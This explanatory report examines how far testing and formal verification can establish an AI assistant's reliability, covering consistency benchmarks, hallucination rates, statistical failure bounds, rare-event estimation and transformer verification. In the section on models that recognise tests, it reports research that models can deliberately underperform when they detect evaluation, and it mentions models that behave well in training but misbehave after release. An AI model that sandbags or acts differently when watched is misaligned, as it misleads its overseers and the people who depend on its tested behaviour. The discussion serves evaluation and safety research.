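| Model, at the highest reasoning effort tested | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9 per cent of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5 per cent correctly in all four, so nearly all its failures are repeatable. A tester could find most of them by asking each question once, but would have to ask a less consistent model each question several times.

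Repeating a question does not reveal failures that appear only when its details change. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it mostly had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. An airline that tested one version of each refund question could easily miss the version its assistant gets wrong, and changing vendors might not fix the problem.

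Consistency also depended on how much reasoning a model did before it answered, which vendors let customers reduce to save money. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent at low reasoning effort.

The figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it, which makes the questions harder for models than ordinary ones. Misreading pictures caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a refund assistant may never receive a picture. On text-only families of questions, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent for consistency.

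People correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the questions they tried, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5's single-try score, although they saw only one question from each family. The researchers did not ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how consistent people would be.

Kelly and colleagues took the idea of requiring several correct answers in a row from τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. Other researchers have tested models on reworded problems, though mostly difficult ones, such as competition mathematics. Kelly and colleagues knew of no other benchmark that combined repetition with changed wording on simple questions about both text and pictures. They also cite Rabanser and colleagues, who found that consistency and tolerance of changes have improved more slowly than accuracy on several benchmarks for agents. A vendor that reports rising accuracy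 may therefore overstate how much more dependable its product has become.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

An assistant that doesn't know a rule can say so and send the passenger to a clerk, or it can guess. Ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure the two behaviours separately. At launch, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

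The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health and business. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that answers many questions correctly can therefore still have a high hallucination rate if it guesses at the rest instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy of any model tested and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent.

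Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. The lowest hallucination rates are about 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The next lowest is 8 per cent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

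The airline would care most about the share of all questions that the assistant answers wrongly, since under the airline's claim the assistant may decline to answer but must not misstate the rules. This share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. A model that answered 60 per cent of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4 per cent of the rest would be wrong on 1.6 per cent of all questions. If the airline had enough clerks to take the declined questions, it might prefer this model to one that answered 79 per cent of questions correctly and 12 per cent wrongly.

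Benchmarks score answers like "I don't know" differently. TruthfulQA counts such an answer as truthful, and AA-Omniscience does not penalise it in the net score. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because their questions are harmless and simple. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent, although a refusal would not break the airline's rule.

The term "hallucination rate" can also describe very different measurements. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of its test, down from 92 per cent for the model's predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for the same model first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the figures represented its best estimate. A buyer cannot tell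 from the percentage alone which questions were asked or what it is a percentage of.

### Benchmarks closer to real work

Benchmark designers have dealt with some of the faults that OpenAI listed in 2022. A newer concern is that models may have learned a published benchmark's answers during training. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began basing 60 per cent of its overall index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. The 86 models it compared on the AA-Omniscience benchmark did almost equally well on public and private questions, so there is little sign that learned answers had distorted those results.

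Some tests now resemble the airline's task. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, a model answers questions about long professional documents and must account for their tables, footnotes and exclusions. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion that experts have set. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best result in September 2026 was 33.2 per cent, for GPT-6 Astra. Another benchmark, τ³-Banking, tests whether an agent can find the right rules in a large document collection and resolve a bank customer's problem.

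A high score on either benchmark would be a good reason to shortlist a model. But a bank's customers ask different questions from an airline's passengers, and neither benchmark includes the airline's prompt or its refund pages. The airline would have to write its own test, though it could borrow the designs described above. One set of questions might cover a refund requested 23 hours after booking, one requested 25 hours after, a refund on the cheapest fare, and a refund on a ticket the passenger has already changed. The answer should stay the same if only the passenger's name or destination changes. The airline's clerks could run each question several times and record wrong answers and refusals separately. They could take the wording from old conversations between passengers and human staff to make the questions more realistic, though passengers may write differently to a machine.

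## How much testing would it take to promise a failure rate?

The airline wants to promise, with 95 per cent confidence, that its assistant misstates the refund rules in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. The evidence supports that promise if its clerks check about 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from the kind that passengers have, and find no errors. A promise of 1 in a million would require about three million error-free conversations. Statisticians knew how to calculate these numbers decades before GPT-3, but meeting the conditions that make the calculation valid is harder.

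### A run of clean tests

Let *p* be the assistant's true, unknown failure rate. One random conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the chances for the next, all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that fails once in 100 conversations has a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 without an error. After 300 clean tests, the airline can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence, because an assistant that bad would pass them all less than one time in 20.

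To find the confidence bound for any number of tests, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Promised failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures a day that the promise allows, at a million conversations a day |
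|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

The last column shows the highest average number of failures per day that the promise would allow. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but 2,995 tests without a failure cannot show that.

Vendors can easily make a short run of clean tests sound better than it is. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. According to Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, a model that responds harmfully once in 1,000 times has a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. A clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174, and Kaur wants laboratories to publish that figure instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined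 were large enough to support a promised failure rate of 1 in 100. The largest had 2,100 questions, too few to support a promise of 1 in 1,000.

### When some tests fail

If the clerks find errors, the airline can use the Clopper–Pearson method. For *k* failures in *n* tests, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding the terms from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*

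As before, C(*n*, *i*) counts the ways to choose *i* things from *n*. With no failures, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one above. Otherwise, a computer solves the equation.

One failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of 0.158 per cent, or about 1 in 630. The airline could no longer promise 1 in 1,000, even though the failure rate it observed was only a third of that. To support the promise, it would need about 4,750 tests with one failure, 6,300 with two, or 17,000 with ten. It has to choose the number of tests before it starts. If the clerks keep testing after a failure until the result looks good enough, they give a bad assistant extra chances to pass, and the confidence is no longer 95 per cent.

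An assistant that barely meets the promised failure rate will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure, and even at 1 in 10,000 the chance is only 74 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software that learns by trial and error, notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A vendor can therefore do much less testing if it promises a higher failure rate than it believes its product has.

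The method also gives a lower bound. Kaur applies it to Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. This interval is two-sided, so it leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. For a test with no failures, the two-sided version gives an upper bound of about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, so a buyer comparing bounds from two vendors should check which version each has used.

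Comparing two models' failure rates takes more tests than showing that one model's rate is below a given limit. Suppose a vendor's old model fails 1 per cent of the time and its new model fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Kaur calculates that the vendor would need to test each model on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

### What aircraft software has in common with a chatbot

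Engineers had already met this problem with software whose failure could kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

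Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing or have very strong grounds for confidence beforehand.

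Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which engineers had to increase the total testing time almost twelvefold to make the average time between failures less than four times as long. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

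The argument applies less strongly to the airline's assistant. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second in real time, so a tester cannot run through a year of flying in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system with infrequent inputs and quick tests would be different. By their formula, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need 1.32 years of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time.

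A refund assistant is much more like the slow system, and a vendor can run thousands of simulated conversations at once on its servers. If each costs one cent, three million would cost $30,000, which an airline could afford for an important product. For a target of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester needs three billion clean runs, which would cost $30 million at the same price.

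But someone also has to judge the answers. Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, and this is true of refund conversations. If two clerks each spend two minutes on every conversation, 3,000 conversations take 200 hours. Three million take 200,000 hours, or more than a century for one full-time employee. The airline can test a promise of 1 in 1,000 with human judges, but a promise of 1 in a million would require an automated judge, which makes errors of its own.

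### Reworded questions

A developer who needs 3,000 tests could write 300 questions and have a computer reword each one ten ways, but the resulting tests would not be independent. If the assistant answers one version of a question correctly, it will probably answer the other nine correctly too, so those nine add less evidence than nine new questions would.

Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten versions and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The airline's 3,000 tests then count as about 1,580 independent tests, and if none fail, they support a promise of a failure rate no higher than about 1 in 530. If all ten versions always gave the same result, the tests would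 count as only 300. Kaur treats this formula as an approximation and recommends that vendors publish a bound from a statistical model of the clusters.

Repeating a prompt causes the same difficulty. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and counted the four prompts that led to a bad response. It did not report the total number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad.

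### Questions that passengers would ask

A test with no failures is evidence only about the kinds of conversation it included. If the airline's test has no questions about bereavement fares, the assistant could pass and then give a wrong answer to everyone who asks about them.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, by two measures of textual similarity. The designers wanted prompts that resemble attacks, so this is not necessarily a fault.

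If the airline knows the mix of questions customers ask in real use, it can correct the results of a test that used a different mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to sort the tests into classes and reweight the results by how often each class should occur in use. Suppose the clerks test 2,000 simple cancellations and find 2 errors, then test 1,000 journeys broken off halfway and find 50. The raw failure rate is 52 in 3,000, or 1.73 per cent. In a quiet month, when one real conversation in ten concerns a broken journey, reweighting gives the 0.59 per cent calculated earlier.

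Reweighting cannot provide evidence about a class that nobody tested, and estimates for small classes remain imprecise. A hundred tests on bereavement fares without a failure would support an upper bound of only about 3 per cent on the failure rate for those passengers.

Wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, would respond harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million tries, but to the worst of its 25 paraphrases 28 per cent of the time. The model's makers had trained it to refuse such requests, and answers to refund questions may be less sensitive to wording.

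### An automated judge

Suppose the airline replaces its clerks with a second language model, a judge that catches 80 per cent of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 0.5 per cent of good ones. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations, it gives 100 wrong answers in 100,000. The judge flags 80 of those and about 500 good ones, so the apparent failure rate is 0.58 per cent, almost six times the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

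If the airline knows the judge's two error rates, it can correct the apparent failure rate. It subtracts the false-alarm rate, then divides by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate, which gives (0.0058 − 0.005) / (0.8 − 0.005), or about 1 in 1,000. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.4 per cent instead of 0.5, the same 580 flags would imply a failure rate of 2.3 in 1,000. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the clerks would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 19,000 good answers.

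It would take the clerks less time to reread only the 580 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but they would still miss the wrong answers that the judge did not flag. Since the judge catches only 80 per cent of failures, the airline would need 3,750 tests without a confirmed failure, instead of 3,000, to support its promise. It would also need a good collection of wrong answers to establish that 80 per cent figure.

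*Noisy but Valid* (2026) formalises this correction. A tester uses a small set of answers labelled by people to estimate the judge's errors, then applies the judge to a much larger set. The tester sets the pass mark to account for those errors and the uncertainty about them, which limits the chance of certifying an unreliable model.

### A model that changes or recognises a test

When the clerks find a wrong answer, the engineers will want to fix it, perhaps by adding a sentence to the assistant's prompt. They cannot then count the earlier clean tests together with the later ones, because the earlier tests were run on a different configuration. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. So the airline has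 to start again at zero, preferably with new questions, since the engineers have just adjusted the assistant to answer an old one. It also has to start again if the vendor updates the model, and the contract determines whether the airline will be told about the update.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. For the airline, the danger would be an assistant that behaves more carefully in tests than with passengers. Running more tests would not solve this. Kaur argues that if a model chooses how to behave as soon as it infers that it is being evaluated, all the results depend on that one choice, which limits what they can reveal, however many there are.

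This risk is probably smaller for the airline than for a laboratory that tests for dangerous abilities, because there is no obvious reason for a model to withhold correct answers about refunds. The airline can reduce the risk by sending test questions through its website, with realistic booking references and typing errors. It would be better to run a small pilot in which the clerks check a random sample of real conversations. Using actual passengers' questions also solves most of the problem of representativeness, but some passengers will receive wrong answers before the airline has its evidence.

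### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of tests. One is importance sampling, in which the tester makes the failure more common and then corrects for the increase. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who ran it 500 times would probably never see that answer. The tester instead alters the model so that it gives the answer once in ten tries, which is 1,000 times as often. The altered model gives it about 50 times in 500 tries. Each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 failures in 500 tries, or 1 in 10,000.

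Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea by altering the inputs instead of the model. They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code. For each combination, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token was the model's top choice. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then tried to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would almost never have produced any of these tokens in that many runs.

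Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, which extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs to extreme cases, did less well but still beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton were interested in it partly because it might work where nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, as with a model that behaves well in training but misbehaves when it detects signs that it has been released.

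The methods often estimated the probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not know those probabilities, since they are what the developer is trying to estimate. Their own method reaches the rare event through a series of less rare steps and returns zero less often. On small models, it was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better, and they suggest a safety auditor might prefer it.

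Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from more realistic models. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each once by always choosing the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them. The researchers then altered the models' internal numbers to make harmful answers more likely, and corrected their estimates for the change. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an airline that rents a model through an API cannot use it.

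Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took a different approach, which a customer could in principle apply through an API. For each question in a test, they measured the probability *p* that the model would misbehave. Most of the risk comes from the few worst questions, and a larger set will usually contain worse ones. They found that plotting −log(−log *p*) for the ten worst questions against the logarithm of the number of questions gives roughly a straight line. Extending the line forecasts *p* for the worst question in a much larger set.

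Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests was too low 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a serious failure is likely after launch, but too imprecise for the airline, which could not promise a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 when the true rate might well be 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would make the same kinds of requests as the testers.

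Nazeri and colleagues object that none of these estimates is guaranteed to be accurate. Three thousand clean tests give the airline a bound with a known chance of being wrong, if the conditions hold. An estimate from importance sampling may be much closer to the truth, but if the altered model never produces the kind of failure that passengers will meet, the estimate can be far too low with nothing in the results to show it. Nazeri and colleagues, like Wadhwa and colleagues, have instead worked on sound bounds, which are guaranteed by mathematical proof.

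Proof can also reduce the amount of testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that has been proved correct except in a small set of cases, so the tester needs to sample only those cases. Suppose the airline answered 99 per cent of refund questions with ordinary software that it had proved correct, and passed the other 1 per cent to a language model. To promise at most 1 failure in a million overall, the airline would have to show that the model fails at most once in 10,000 of the questions it receives. That would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, instead of three million.

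## Why could formal verification not be applied to GPT-3?

A proof could give the airline a guarantee that testing cannot, because it also covers cases nobody thought to try. By 2021, researchers could prove such guarantees for some neural networks that read text, but most of these networks were tiny compared with GPT-3, and all sorted texts into categories instead of writing them. The proofs showed that small changes to the input would not change the category, but they did not show that an answer was true.

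### What a verifier proves

A neural network is a long calculation. It turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from earlier in the network. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the region.

For language, the usual property is robustness. The airline might use a small network to sort passengers' messages into "refund" and "other". The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its word vector, and computes a score for each category. For one refund message, the region might contain every version in which one word's vector moves by at most *ε*. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the "refund" score minus the "other" score across the region. If that bound is above zero,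 every version in the region gets the label "refund". The largest *ε* for which the proof succeeds is called the certified radius.

The region contains infinitely many points, so instead of testing each one, the verifier can calculate with ranges, a method called interval bound propagation. Suppose a neuron computes *z* = 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest possible *z* is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8, and the smallest is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. If the property were "*z* is greater than 1", the minimum of 1.2 would prove it. Otherwise, the verifier passes the range [1.2, 1.8] to the next layer and continues until it reaches the output.

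### How the bounds loosen

Intervals do not record how numbers depend on one another. If a later neuron computes *z* − *z*, the answer is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the two copies of *z* as unrelated, so it computes a lower limit of 1.2 − 1.8 and an upper limit of 1.8 − 1.2, which gives [−0.6, 0.6].

The neurons in a layer share the same inputs, so their outputs are related. Treating those outputs as independent makes the calculated ranges too wide, which is a milder form of the error that occurs when a number is subtracted from itself. Each later layer widens the ranges further. After enough layers, the range for the difference between the two scores may include zero even though the network would never change its label.

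The bounds are still sound, because the true value always lies inside them. But the method is incomplete, so it can fail to prove something true. If an airline's verifier could not prove a property, the airline would not know whether its network was unreliable or the bounds were too loose.

Verifiers can reduce this error by tracking where each number came from. A verifier can write *a* as 1 + 0.1*e*₁ and *b* as 0.5 + 0.1*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ each range from −1 to 1. Then *z* is 1.5 + 0.2*e*₁ − 0.1*e*₂, and *z* − *z* is exactly 0. A region described in this way is called a zonotope. In a related method, linear bound propagation, the verifier keeps two linear formulas for each neuron, one that is never above the true value and one that is never below it.

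Both methods handle sums and multiplication by fixed weights exactly, but they can only approximate a network's non-linear steps. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A verifier could avoid this approximation by treating the two cases of each ReLU separately, but 30 neurons that might go either way give up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Good algorithms skip many of them, but exact verification is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, which means that the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst cases. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites this 2017 result as the reason to settle for bounds. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) notes that researchers therefore usually choose sound but incomplete methods for larger networks.

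### Proofs about changes of wording

Small changes of wording can make a network give the wrong answer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One network correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

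Jia and colleagues wanted to prove that no such replacement could change a label. They allowed up to eight similar words for each word in a review, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions. For each word, they drew the smallest box that contained the vectors of all its permitted replacements, then propagated the box's intervals through the network. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the most promising candidates, to search for versions that fooled the network. Because the search can miss some, it gives an upper limit on the share of reviews that the network labels correctly in every version, while the proof gives a lower limit.

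| How they trained the network | Correct on the versions the search found | Proved correct on every version |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly reworded copies of the reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To keep the interval bounds favourable | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the third network, the true figure must lie between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent, so the proof is almost as strong as it could be. For the second, it could be between 0.3 and 35.2 per cent. The method succeeded on the third network because Jia and colleagues had trained it to be easy to verify. This training lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 in this way, and nobody can make a finished model easy to verify without changing its weights.

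The networks were also small. The most successful one processed the word vectors with a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words. It then averaged the results and put the average through two more layers, the first of which passed only 100 numbers to the second.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids analyzing the calculations inside the network. It makes many copies of a review, randomly replaces words in them with related ones, has the network label each copy, and takes the most common label as the result. Synonyms have heavily overlapping replacement lists, so substituting a synonym in the original review can change the share of copies given each label only by a limited amount.

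Suppose the network labels 90 per cent of the random copies positive and 10 per cent negative. An attacker replaces five words with synonyms, and each synonym's list shares 95 of its 100 words with the original word's list. The chance that all five random replacements come from the shared parts is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. The vote can shift by at most 23 percentage points, to 67 against 33, so the label stays positive. If the attacker can replace 15 such words, the vote could shift by up to 54 points, and the label is no longer guaranteed.

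With this method, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35 per cent of IMDB reviews using BERT, a Google model whose smaller standard version has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. An attack had reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91 to 20.1 per cent. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to BERT itself, so a company would have to run the model many times for every message. The guarantee is also statistical, because Ye and colleagues estimated each vote from a sample of copies. This leaves a small chance, which they set, of certifying a review wrongly.

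### Why attention is hard to bound

BERT and GPT-3 are both transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token it can draw on, which gives a score for each of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the transformer uses these shares as weights to average the tokens' values. The representation of "refundable" in a passenger's message can therefore reflect a "not" several words earlier.

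Shi and colleagues, who built the first verifier for transformers, identified two difficulties. The first is that attention multiplies two uncertain numbers, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. The second is that each position depends on many others, so uncertainty about one word spreads to the rest, and tracking every connection takes a lot of time and memory.

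The first difficulty is that a verifier's bounds on a product can loosen quickly as the ranges of the two factors widen. If *x* lies between 1 and 3 and *y* between 2 and 4, the verifier can use 2*x* + *y* − 2 as a lower bound on *xy*. This bound is exact when *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, but when *x* is 3 and *y* is 4, the product is 12 and the bound is only 8. If both ranges were ten times as wide, the largest gap would grow from 4 to 400. Loose ranges from one layer therefore produce much looser ones in the next.

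Shi and colleagues tested their linear bounds on models with up to three layers, which labelled reviews from the website Yelp and film-review sentences as positive or negative. They let one word's vector move and calculated the certified radius. They also tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest replacement that really did change the label. These are their averages for ten Yelp examples:

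| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column hardly changes, so by this measure the deeper models were no easier to fool. But with three layers, the linear bounds could guarantee only about 7 per cent of that distance, compared with 48 per cent for one layer, and interval bounds were useless. Shi and colleagues did not try BERT, which they considered "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

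Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) presented DeepT, a verifier that uses a new kind of zonotope, in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. They reported average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. DeepT was also the first verifier to certify transformers on long sequences in which each word could be replaced by any of its synonyms.

How much DeepT improved on Shi and colleagues' work depends on which version of their method it is compared with. Shi and colleagues tried a fast version and a slower one that traces every bound back to the input. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that DeepT is more efficient than the slower version but does not produce better results. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as slower than the fast version but more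 precise. In its tests on Yelp reviews, the fast version certified an average radius of 0.137 for a three-layer model and 0.0056 for a six-layer one, while DeepT certified 0.194 and 0.088. DeepT's advantage grew with depth, but its own radius fell to 0.025 at 12 layers.

### Scale, open-ended output and missing definitions

None of these methods came close to proving anything useful about what GPT-3 would write. One reason was its size. Where researchers give only the dimensions of a transformer, a rough count of the weights in its layers is possible:

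| Work | Model | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Convolutional network with a final stage 100 numbers wide | Not stated |
| Shi and colleagues | 3-layer transformer, 256 numbers per token | 1.6 million |
| Ye and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers in its smaller version | 110 million |
| Bonaert and colleagues' DeepT, as Zhang and colleagues tested it | 12-layer transformer, 128 numbers per token | 1.2 million |
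| For comparison: GPT-3 | 96-layer transformer | 175 billion |

GPT-3 has about 110,000 times as many weights as Shi and colleagues' largest model, so each calculation would take far more computation. Its depth is a worse problem. In the Yelp results, adding the third layer roughly halved the radius that linear bounds could certify. If each of another 93 layers halved it again, the radius would shrink by a factor of 10²⁸, far below the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. This is only an illustration, since the loss varies between networks, but it shows why faster computers alone would not have made the method work. Bound propagation also requires the weights, so OpenAI could have attempted it but the airline could not.

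Ye and colleagues' voting method is an exception because it needs only the model's answers. A customer could in principle have used it through OpenAI's API. The airline could have asked GPT-3 to label randomly altered copies of a passenger's message as "refund" or "other" and taken the most common label. That might have produced a certificate for the label, provided GPT-3 could still label the altered copies correctly. But the airline wants an assistant that writes replies, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among a hundred differently worded paragraphs.

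Open-ended output was a separate obstacle. A classifier's answer is one of a few labels, and the verifier only has to show that one score stays above the others. GPT-3 chooses from about 50,000 tokens at every step, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. A verifier could treat each next token as a label, but if the region of inputs allows two different first tokens, it has to follow both, and each may allow several second tokens. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for machine translation, where the output is also a sequence.

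Robustness is also the wrong property for written answers. An assistant might reply "You have 24 hours from booking to cancel for a full refund" to one version of a question and "Cancel within a day of booking and we'll return everything you paid" to another. Both answers are right, but a robustness test would count the change in text as a failure. As with consistency, an assistant could be perfectly robust and still give the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

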